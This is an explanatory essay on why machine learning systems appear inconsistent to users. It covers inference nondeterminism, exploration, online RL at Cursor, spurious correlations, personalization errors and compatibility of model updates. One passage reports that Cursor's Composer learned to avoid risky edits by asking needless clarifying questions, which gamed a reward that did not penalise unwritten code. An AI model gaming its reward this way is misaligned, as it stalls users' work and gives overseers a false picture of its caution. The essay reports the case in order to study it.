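Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why this affects chatbots. To save time, a server processes several people's requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch's size can change how the server splits up its sums and therefore how it rounds them. The number of people using the service can therefore affect an answer, although their text doesn't leak into it.

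The differences are tiny, but they can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run with the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Even at temperature 0, the two answers diverged from that word on. According to *The Unseen Variable*, Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. After the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical.

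Rounding can also change whether an answer is correct. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, which fell to zero at higher numerical precision. The competition had only 30 problems, so a few changed answers made a large difference. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites other tests in which accuracy at temperature 0 fluctuated by double-digit percentages.

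Developers can separate the three explanations if they keep the prompt, stored memory and settings the same.

| What differs | How it arises | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters | The maker retrains or replaces the model | Run the old and new versions on the same prompts, with sampling and rounding differences removed |
| The random choice of tokens | The software picks tokens by chance | Repeat the prompt at temperature 0 and see whether most of the variation disappears |
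| The rounding | Batch size or hardware changes the order of the sums | Stay at temperature 0 and repeat with more precise numbers or with software that ignores batch size |

Software that makes inference deterministic slows the service down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. SGLang also lets a developer fix the seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable even with random sampling.

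People who use a chatbot through an ordinary app usually can't run these tests, because they don't control the hardware or the version. They can ask the same question many times in fresh conversations and compare how often each kind of answer appears, which gives them a better picture of the chatbot's behaviour than a single answer. A model can give either of two answers while in the same state, and the user's mistake is to expect only one of them.

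### When a system is experimenting

Some systems vary their behaviour to learn. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a high reward. Its current way of choosing actions is called its policy. A system that always chose the action with the best record so far might never find a better one, so designers make it try others from time to time, which is called exploration.

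A music app might play its best guess nine times out of ten and a random song otherwise. In 20 songs, there is an 88% chance that at least one is random. A listener who hears a random polka may think the app has learned that they like polkas, when it hasn't yet learned whether they do. If they let the song play to the end out of curiosity, the app may count this as approval and play more polkas, helping to make the listener's initially false belief true.

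Exploration can use the same random choices as ordinary sampling, but the system learns from the response, so a user who repeats a request to test the system may also change it. A developer can stop the learning, put the system in the same situation many times and count its choices, since a settled preference will come up often and an experiment only occasionally. A user who sees one choice doesn't have that count to tell them apart, and few products label which of their suggestions are experiments.

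### A code-completion tool that changed during the day

Developers of language models usually don't change a model's parameters between releases, but the makers of the programming tool Cursor retrained some of its models on live use. Cursor's Tab feature predicted a programmer's next edit, which the programmer could accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how they used more than 400 million requests a day to improve Tab.

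They give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earned 0.75, a rejected one cost 0.25, and showing nothing earned 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Tab's model did best by making a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance was above 25%. When Tab showed nothing, a programmer couldn't tell whether the model had no useful prediction or had a reasonable one with a chance of acceptance just below 25%.

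The training method worked only with data from the version it was improving. Cursor therefore released a version, recorded which suggestions people accepted, adjusted the parameters and released the next version. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours, so a programmer could use several versions in one working day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

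Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. The company first tested each one to check that it had not become significantly worse.

During this process, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. A programmer could easily have mistaken this for sensible caution, or for a sign that their instructions were unclear. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

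Frequent updates don't necessarily mean large changes. Each version of Tab or Composer started from the previous version's parameters, so neighbouring versions probably agreed on most things, though Cursor's accounts give no churn figures that would confirm this. The training also pooled data from many people, so a programmer who kept rejecting one kind of suggestion to teach Tab their taste contributed only a handful of examples to a model that handled hundreds of millions of requests a day.

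### Does instability undermine human-machine interaction?

*Human Machine Interaction and Security in the Era of Modern Machine Learning* (Leventi-Peetz, 2023) argues that models with almost the same accuracy can give different results, and that large models tend to learn shortcuts that fail in practice. Even developers have a limited understanding of what they have built, which leaves users with little choice except to trust a system blindly or refuse to use it. Leventi-Peetz, who works at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes the security of many new kinds of human-machine interaction as inadequate.

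The claims about models are mostly sound. The paper relies partly on D'Amour and colleagues, and later experiments on fine-tuned language models support the same conclusion. But Leventi-Peetz goes too far in saying higher accuracy doesn't help. Two models that are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions can disagree on up to 20% of them, while two that are 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2%. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image classifier with 86% accuracy, and its copies disagreed on 6% of ordinary images, compared with 16% for ResNet-50. But accuracy on familiar data doesn't guarantee agreement on other data, since the larger model's copies still disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet images.

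The claims about users have much less support. Leventi-Peetz cites research in which people who used machine learning in finance worried that their models might learn the wrong things. This is evidence of concern, but not of wrong predictions or bad decisions. The paper reports no user experiments of its own.

Unstable learning does not necessarily make a system hard for its users to predict. Someone who uses the same unchanged model for a year encounters only one of the many models that training could have produced, and can get to know its peculiarities. The instability affects this person only if the maker replaces the model or if they compare answers with somebody who uses a differently trained one. Even then, the effect depends on what they believe about the model. If they expect it to be right about nine times in ten, they will still be correct after a retraining that leaves accuracy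 at 90%, but if they have learned to trust it with invoices and not with receipts, that belief may no longer be accurate.

The argument is more plausible for products like Tab, whose users may encounter several versions in a day. Tab's higher acceptance rate suggests that people can benefit from a model that keeps changing. But it doesn't show whether they could predict what Tab would do, since programmers can judge a suggestion they didn't expect.

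## How do spurious correlations mislead users about what was learned?

Comparing copies of a model can reveal answers that depend on chance during training, but not a mistake that every copy learned from the same data. Such a mistake often starts with a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Users rarely see the pattern, and when the system gives right answers, they conclude that it learned the right rule. But a wrong rule can also give right answers as long as new cases resemble the training data.

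### Right answers from a wrong rule

Suppose somebody trains a classifier on 100 photos of wolves and 100 of dogs. Snow appears in 95 of the wolf photos and 5 of the dog photos. The rule "snow means wolf" then gets 95 wolves and 95 dogs right, or 190 photos out of 200, without using anything about the animals. With equal numbers of wolves and dogs, the rule's accuracy is

½ × (*p* + 1 − *q*),

where *p* is the share of wolf photos with snow and *q* is the share of dog photos with snow. If snow is equally common with both animals, *p* and *q* cancel out and the rule is right half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. It makes no difference whether the new photos nearly all show snow or hardly any do.

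A user who checks only familiar photos can't distinguish this classifier from one that recognises wolves but gets one photo in 20 wrong. Only ten of the 200 photos, the five wolves without snow and the five dogs with it, could expose the snow rule. A user who tries ten photos at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of these exceptions. If one turns up, the wrong answer looks like an ordinary error. The user's false belief becomes a mismatch when they rely on the classifier, for example to identify a dog in the snow.

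### Shortcut learning

Researchers had studied failures like this for years under names such as "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped them under the name "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions.

To illustrate a spurious correlation, researchers trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their location.

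At least three rules fitted the training images. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, which differed because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the images showed which rule the researchers wanted. People would normally go by shape, so someone who saw only the network's correct answers would probably assume that it did too.

Developers can make the same mistake as users because they usually split their data at random into a training set and a test set, so both contain the same misleading patterns. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. Cows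 usually stand on grass, so a larger collection of cow photos will still mostly show grass.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

One possible remedy is to show users which parts of an input led to a prediction. The best-known test of this is a small experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which trained a classifier on 20 photos hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the photo, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

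The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, eight of which were right. The classifier had misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with explanations and answered the questions again.

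The explanations came from LIME, a method the paper introduced. LIME divides a photo into patches, makes many copies with some patches missing, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple model to the results to estimate how much each patch contributed to the prediction, and displays the patches that contributed most.

Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the cue. No comparison group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The students also had advantages that most users lack. Two of their ten photos revealed the cue, compared with one in 20 in the earlier example, and they already knew what a spurious correlation was.

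Retellings of the husky example can make the classifier's fault sound accidental. Leventi-Peetz, for instance, uses the husky picture to illustrate spurious correlations without mentioning that the researchers caused the fault on purpose.

Ribeiro and colleagues also studied a fault that nobody had planted. A classifier that sorted online discussion group messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words, and tested both versions on web pages about religion.

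| Classifier | Accuracy on discussion groups | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| After removing misleading words | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. So Leventi-Peetz's claim that higher accuracy doesn't help is stronger for spurious correlations than for unstable learning.

People recruited online, who were not machine learning experts, were good at choosing the better of two classifiers when they saw explanations from both side by side. Others improved the worse classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant. Three rounds of deletion, each with a different person, took just under 11 minutes altogether. Nobody had told the participants which words to suspect, but they knew enough about religion to see that "Posting" was unrelated to it.

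### When nobody suspects the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) reported less encouraging results in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images, and they asked whether explanations would reveal the problem.

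They trained classifiers to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and identify dog breeds. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To test whether a model relied on this cue, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes, and counted how many the model then switched to the cue's class. They called a model spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the cues.

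The researchers compared three kinds of explanation. Heat maps mark the parts of an image that affected the prediction most. Concept tests measure how strongly a class depends on something the user names, such as floppy ears. The third method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction.

Heat maps were fairly good at marking a visible cue when the image contained one. For bone age, their similarity to an ideal map (where 1 means identical) was 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background. The maps also tended to highlight the tag in normal models that didn't use it, which could lead someone to reject a good model. Concept tests were less prone to such false alarms, but they revealed nothing unusual unless the user tested the cue itself.

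Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious cues and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

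| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the concept tests brought the spurious model's median rating below the middle of the scale, and only when participants had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was effective when people didn't know about the cue. The medians support a slightly more favorable interpretation, because unwarned participants who saw heat maps or concept tests rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one. But a middling rating is a weak response to a classifier that a small added cue can fool. The warning wasn't enough by itself either, since warned participants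 who saw only predictions still gave the spurious model a 4.

### What explanations can and can't reveal

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The students in the husky experiment had to say how the classifier worked, which encouraged them to look for a cue, and several of their photos contained an obvious one. Adebayo's participants had to decide whether to recommend a model, and a person may notice something odd in a heat map without knowing whether it matters.

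According to Adebayo and colleagues, a user can confirm with a heat map that a model relies on a visible cue by choosing an image that contains the cue and asking about the class the cue goes with. A ranking of training images also requires a suitable test image, and a concept test requires the user to name the cue in advance. All this is easy for someone who already suspects a cue such as snow. A heat map is much less useful if the cue is a blur, because marking the background doesn't show whether the model relied on its content, colour or sharpness.

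*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help detect even unknown spurious cues, and offers a way to compare how well different explanation methods do this. But because the a score evaluates the method, a good one wouldn't by itself show that a person looking at one model would notice that it relied on such a cue.

Users who don't suspect a particular correlation may do better to look for unusual cases. Testing the classifier on a husky in the snow and a wolf on grass would show that it relies on snow, even without an explanation of its predictions, although the user would still have to think of changing the background.

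### Learning from one person

The misleading patterns described so far came from how people had collected the data. When a system learns from one person, it has so few examples that some patterns will also appear by chance.

Imagine an app that suggests a restaurant each evening and records whether the user accepts. It also records 20 irrelevant yes-or-no details, such as whether it is raining. Suppose each detail is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" and independent of everything else. After *n* evenings, the chance that at least one of *m* details matches the user's choices perfectly is

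1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵐ.

With 20 details, the chance that at least one fits every evening by coincidence is 47% over five evenings and about 1 in 50,000 over 20 evenings. More data therefore rules out most coincidences. It helps less with a pattern that is real but temporary, like the lower temperatures while the Nest owner's daughter was visiting.

Assistants built on language models have general knowledge before they learn anything about a user, so they are unlikely to connect rain with a taste for noodles. But this knowledge also includes what people of a certain age or profession are usually like, and an assistant can use it to fill in what the user never said.

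### Three facts and a made-up apartment

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 invented people. The models then did six tasks for each person, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing their apartment. In one illustration, the user is a software engineer who went climbing and whose cat knocked over a coffee, and a model might infer that the user is probably single and enjoys indie rock.

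A separate model sorted every claim into one of four groups. *Grounded* claims restated a fact, and *reasonable* claims went one common-sense step further. *Stereotype* claims relied on assumptions about what such people are usually like, and *fabricated* claims had no basis. The researchers counted stereotypes and fabrications as over-inference, which made up 35% to 49% of claims, depending on the model. A person who checked 400 claims agreed with the judging model 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

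Some tasks practically required invention, such as describing an apartment from three facts about its owner. Over-inference ranged from 27% on the most concrete task to 59% on the most imaginative, but someone who asks for an imaginary description presumably knows it is imaginary. A guess is more likely to mislead if the assistant stores it and later treats it as a fact. In a pilot with eight rounds of conversation, 9 of the 12 models steadily added inferred traits to a profile of the user, roughly 5 to 15 per round. The five models that added traits fastest removed at most 5% of their earlier inferences. But the pilot had only two invented users, and the models had instructions to preserve earlier traits, so products with better instructions might do better.

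Asking models to check their own claims is not a reliable way to choose between them. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge classed 49% of them that way. Across the 12 models, those that reported the least over-inference tended to over-infer more, though this relationship is uncertain with so few models.

Even a name and an age can affect what an assistant produces. For *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 generate 800 websites from prompts that differed only in the user's name and age. They examined 120 of the 400 personal sites by hand. DeepSeek listed woodworking as a skill for all 15 older men and knitting or crocheting for all 15 older women, and listed neither for anyone else. GPT-4.1's personal sites for older people averaged about 138 lines of code, compared with 165 for younger people. A 71-year-old man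 who has never done woodworking would notice it on his site, but he would be much less likely to notice the shorter code, because he wouldn't have a younger person's site to compare it with.

### True memories in the wrong place

An accurate stored memory can still make an answer worse. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that recommends fast tracks because of its stored information, even though the user currently needs something else. The paper also points out that memories are often sparse and fragmented, so the assistant reduces a person to a few labels.

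*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions about one part of a user's life, with stored memories that included irrelevant facts about other parts. Each model answered every question three times and failed a question if an irrelevant memory inappropriately influenced any of its answers. The median failure rate was 53%, and individual models ranged from 4% to 91%. Swapping the memories between test cases cut failures by a factor of 2 to 12, which suggests that the particular memories were largely responsible. The researchers had searched for cases that would cause failures, so these rates don't show how often such failures happen in everyday use.

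They also tried filtering out irrelevant memories. Under the strictest setting, which kept only memories whose text was similar enough to the question, the failures fell from 50% to zero. But the models then failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97% of cases, up from 20%. A filter that keeps a walnut allergy out of a question about tax might also keep it out of a question about pesto. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took a gentler approach in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, grouping the memories by area of life instead of presenting them in one list. Their best version reduced this kind of leakage by 8.8% on average, and the memories remained useful.

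Having some information about a user may also make a model worse at recognising what information is missing. In *The Severance Problem* (2026), every model identified fewer gaps in its information about the user with memories than without them. Hallucination rates rose from 1% to between 3.7% and 11.7%. The paper recommends giving assistants an explicit list of the kinds of user information they may lack, so that they are more likely to request it.

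### Do users notice?

A chatbot can seem to improve as people get used to it, whether or not it is learning about them. In Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues' *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. It used summaries of earlier conversations, answers from a survey or no personal information. Participants rated both personalised versions as clearly more personalised than the plain one. However, they also rated the plain chatbot as increasingly competent, at about the same rate as the others, although it kept nothing from one day to the next.

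Recognising personalisation is easier than finding everything it has changed. Entezami and Endres also watched 20 people build personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts. Thirteen noticed personalised content, but nobody mentioned personalised design or code. This is weak evidence that they missed something, because the study couldn't show what ChatGPT would have produced for somebody else. All three people who left the colours to ChatGPT got blue and white, which may have been its default. When participants looked through their saved memories, they found most accurate, but several noticed outdated ones or ones from a single conversation that they didn't consider important.

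People can judge the effect of a memory more easily when they see several versions of an answer that use it differently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses people's preferences among such versions to train models, but someone using an ordinary chatbot normally sees only one version. Personalisation can also influence people who recognise it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants recognised when an AI had tailored its arguments to their circumstances, but the tailoring still raised the share who reconsidered a decision from 35.0% to 59.2%.

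Users of a conversational companion in *PAIR* (2026) noticed some wrong generalisations. One had mentioned some occasional activities at the start and found that the companion kept making assumptions based on them. Participants still gave the companion an average of 5.37 out of 7 for learning over time, although its errors in judging how positive or negative they felt showed no significant decline. Nine people said that their corrections didn't last or that they had eventually stopped making them. If a system learns from corrections, its data can look the same whether a user is satisfied or has given up correcting it.

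## What happens to users' knowledge when a model is updated?

People who use a system for long enough often learn where it goes wrong, even if they never find out why. An update can make this knowledge out of date. Here, an update means replacing or retraining a model, or changing the product around it, while people are using it.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied how well updates fit what users have already learned. Their workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the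 new mistakes and may make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

Suppose a doctor uses a model for 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly, and all 50 of the model's mistakes concern younger patients. She accepts its predictions for the elderly patients and correctly works out the other 800 cases herself, so she makes no wrong decisions. An updated model makes only 20 mistakes, but they all concern elderly patients, so if she keeps working the same way, she makes 20 wrong decisions. If she knew what had changed, she could accept the model's predictions for the 800 younger patients, work out only the 200 elderly cases herself, and still make no wrong decisions.

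### Compatible updates

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to people's beliefs. An update is *locally compatible* with a user's mental model if the new model is right in every case where the user trusts the system and the old model was right. In symbols, for every case *x*,

[*m*(*x*) and *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*))] ⇒ *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)).

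Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the old and new models, *A* means that a recommendation is right for case *x*, and *m*(*x*) means that the user trusts the system on that case. An update is *globally compatible* if the new model is right wherever the old one was. This condition leaves *m*(*x*) out of the formula, so an update that meets it is compatible for every user, whatever they have learned to trust.

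The hospital's update is neither. If its 20 new mistakes had all been on younger patients, it would have been locally compatible for this doctor, who checks those patients anyway, but not for a colleague who relied on the model for them.

Few real updates are globally compatible, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close an update comes. Their compatibility score is

*C* = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right).

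For the earlier pair of models that each got 900 of 1,000 questions right, the score is 1 if they make the same mistakes. If they have none in common, the new model fails on 100 of the old one's 900 correct answers, and the score is 800/900, or about 0.89. (Bansal and colleagues write that the score is 0 if all the errors are new, but under their formula that happens only if the new model fails on everything the old one got right.)

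The score gives every case the same weight, so it can stay high even when an update harms a particular user. In the invented hospital, the new model gets right 930 of the 950 cases that the old model got right, so it scores about 0.98, even though the update has made the doctor's main rule unsafe.

### An assistant called Marvin

To test whether compatibility matters to people, Bansal and colleagues built an online game and hired players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In each round, the player saw a box, and an AI assistant called Marvin recommended labelling it "defective" or "not defective". The correct labels were random, so players couldn't learn to judge the boxes themselves and could only learn when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares.

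A player who accepted Marvin's recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The player could instead choose "compute", which always gave the correct label but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting everything earned an average of

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per round.

Computing everything also earned nothing. The only way to make money was to learn which boxes Marvin got wrong.

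The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%, and the researchers compared three kinds of update. In one group, Marvin kept making mistakes on the same kind of box. In the second, a compatible update narrowed the mistakes, for example from all blue squares to only small ones. In the third, an incompatible update made Marvin fail on some boxes it had previously judged correctly.

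Compatible updates improved teams' results. Teams given the incompatible update did worse than teams whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because players had to learn a new set of weaknesses. Their results dropped after the update and later stabilised.

The payoffs made such a result likely. A player who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would earn 3.2 cents per round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the improvement was worth 15 cents, less than the cost of wrongly accepting one recommendation. Players might have gained overall in a longer game, but each such mistake would have taken 80 perfect rounds to earn back. An incompatible update is therefore easier to justify if the next one is far off.

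Relearning was also easier in the game than it would be for the doctor. Players saw the result of each decision immediately, and Marvin's mistakes followed a short rule about visible features. A doctor might wait 30 days to find out whether a prediction was right, and the patients the model got wrong might have nothing obvious in common.

### How compatible is ordinary retraining?

Bansal and colleagues then measured the compatibility of classifiers trained in the usual way. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a small neural network. They trained one version of each on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The quality measure in the table is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient who died, above a randomly chosen negative one.

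| Task | Method | Quality, old | Quality, new | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

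Quality improved every time, but no compatibility score was above 0.76. The lowest, 0.40, means the new classifier was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one got right. If the old classifier was right at least half the time, the new one must have been wrong on at least 30% of all cases. The new classifier ranked patients better than the old one, but its yes-or-no decisions were far less accurate than those of the doctor's 98% accurate model. Better quality therefore doesn't guarantee compatibility, though these scores don't measure how much users lose in a typical update, since few companies would release a model trained on 200 examples and then retrain it on 5,000.

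### A penalty for new mistakes

Retrained models differ partly because several solutions fit the data about equally well, and ordinary training has no reason to choose the one closest to the old model. Bansal and colleagues add such a reason. Training normally minimises a loss *L*, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. They minimise

*L* + λ × *D*

instead. The extra term *D*, which they call dissonance, equals the ordinary loss on cases that the old model got right and zero on the rest. The developer chooses λ. With λ = 1, a mistake on a case that the old model got right costs twice as much as a mistake on one that it got wrong.

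Suppose the hospital's developer can choose between a model that makes 20 new mistakes and one that makes 30 mistakes, all of which the old model also made. Normal training counts each mistake as 1, so the first model has the lower penalty, 20 compared with 30. With λ = 1, each new mistake counts as 2, which raises the first model's penalty to 40 and leaves the second's at 30. Choosing the second model lowers accuracy by one percentage point, but the doctor's rule about elderly patients remains safe to use.

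In the tests on real data, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly. Further gains reduced it more, and very high compatibility could reduce it considerably. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, either on all examples or only on those the old model got right. Both versions did worse than the penalty for new mistakes because the old model's probabilities were unreliable.

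Developers can also teach users about the new model, but frequent updates would make this tiring, and developers often can't summarise the changes in a form that people understand. Teaching can be combined with making updates more compatible, which leaves users with less to learn.

A penalty that treats all cases alike may still protect the wrong cases for a particular user. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) imagine a doctor who specialises in facial moles. An update raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 90% overall but lowers it to 60% for facial moles. They propose giving extra weight to the kinds of cases the user has dealt with before.

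Martinez and colleagues tested the method on records of students answering questions, treating each student as a user. They measured the area under the curve of accuracy against compatibility, which is larger when increasing compatibility reduces accuracy less. For ten students in one dataset, the median improvement was about 10%. One student's result improved by 307%, while three students' results got slightly worse. Personalisation tended to help most when a student's history was unlike everyone else's, though this varied between datasets. The study used only stored data, so nobody used the personalised models. The method also assumes that users' future cases will resemble their past ones, and it would give each user a different model, which could make it harder for colleagues to share advice.

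### What people notice

An updated model can give the same answers as before for different reasons, and a compatibility score would not reflect that change. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) tested whether this matters to users. In one experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous with the help of a model that highlighted the two features behind each prediction. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers said they were updating the model. Everyone then saw the same predictions for another 15 mushrooms, but the highlighted features stayed the same for some people and changed partly or almost completely for others. Two further experiments, with 394 and 412 people, used predictions about whether borrowers would repay loans.

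The changed explanations had no reliable effect on how often people's final answers matched the loan model's. But people's satisfaction with the model and stated trust in it tended to rise when the explanations switched from odd features, such as the month a borrower opened their first credit account, to sensible ones such as income, and to fall when the switch went the other way.

Among people who had understood the original explanations, those who perceived a bigger change were also more likely to think the model had become more accurate, even though they had received no feedback about its accuracy. Wang and Yin suspect that people assume an update is an improvement, which is how new products are usually advertised. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), earlier research found that users often keep trusting a model even when an update makes it perform worse. A doctor who hears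 only that the hospital has a new model could therefore become more confident in it when she should be checking it more.

People may not notice an update that nobody announces. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath*, asked 252 people to identify faces in photographs from the American Civil War. One of two facial recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021, supplied possible matches for each photograph. After each search, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous one. They were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where there was one and in 62% of the cases where there wasn't.

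The old model returned 378 possible matches on average, and the new one returned 20. But the photograph usually changed between searches too, so participants could easily attribute a difference in results to the photograph. They still rated the newer model as more accurate, without knowing which it was. People can therefore respond to a model's quality without recognising that the model has been replaced.

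Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the better model hardly improved people's results, but the update may have helped considerably by retrieving more of the correct matches. People didn't get much better at using the results. Participants found 63% of the correct matches that the new model had retrieved, compared with 56% for the old model, and they made false identifications about as often with both. In a separate test, however, the new model retrieved 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the old one. Multiplying the averages suggests that people would find very roughly 48% of all correct matches with the new model and 30% with the old.

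Users who know that a model has been updated can still form different beliefs about what changed. In a two-week diary study, ten regular users of a photo identification site could switch between an old and a new model. They knew which was new but had to guess how it differed. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. Some thought the new model matched eyes and ears better, while one trusted the old model to consider a wider range of features. One felt the old model was slower, although both took the same time.

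### Drivers after over-the-air updates

Car makers can change how a car drives through over-the-air updates, which are software updates sent remotely. A driver who has learned which roads an assisted-driving system handles well may keep relaxing on those roads after an update has made the system worse on them.

The evidence that this happens is thin. Bansal and colleagues mention Tesla's updates as an example of the problem but did not study drivers. Mohanty and colleagues describe a case from September 2023, when Tesla released a new test version of its Full Self-Driving software. One driver had to intervene to avoid a crash when the car swerved towards the median at high speed on a highway. Several other drivers reported similar problems, and confusion about what had changed was widespread.

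These reports suggest that some cars behaved unexpectedly after the update, but they don't show how often, or whether drivers had been paying less attention because the previous version drove well in the same places. A sudden swerve would also surprise someone who had never used the system. A better test would compare how closely the same drivers watch the same stretches of road before and after an update. Researchers would need the maker's cooperation or careful timing, since an update can arrive mid-study, as one did during the Tesla interviews mentioned earlier.

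A carmaker could also calculate a compatibility score for the car itself by taking the road stretches that the old software handled without the driver's intervention and measuring the share that the new software also handles. This would show where drivers are likely to trust the car too much.

### Language models forget some right answers

Language model researchers usually count *negative flips*, cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. If the old model is right on 80% of questions and 8% of all questions are negative flips, the compatibility score is 1 − 8/80, or 0.9.

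In *MUSCLE*, a project at Apple, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured negative flips in models they had adapted to particular tasks. When they replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of language understanding rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%. But the answers to 10.3% of the questions went from right to wrong, and about as many went from wrong to right. The compatibility score was therefore about 0.86.

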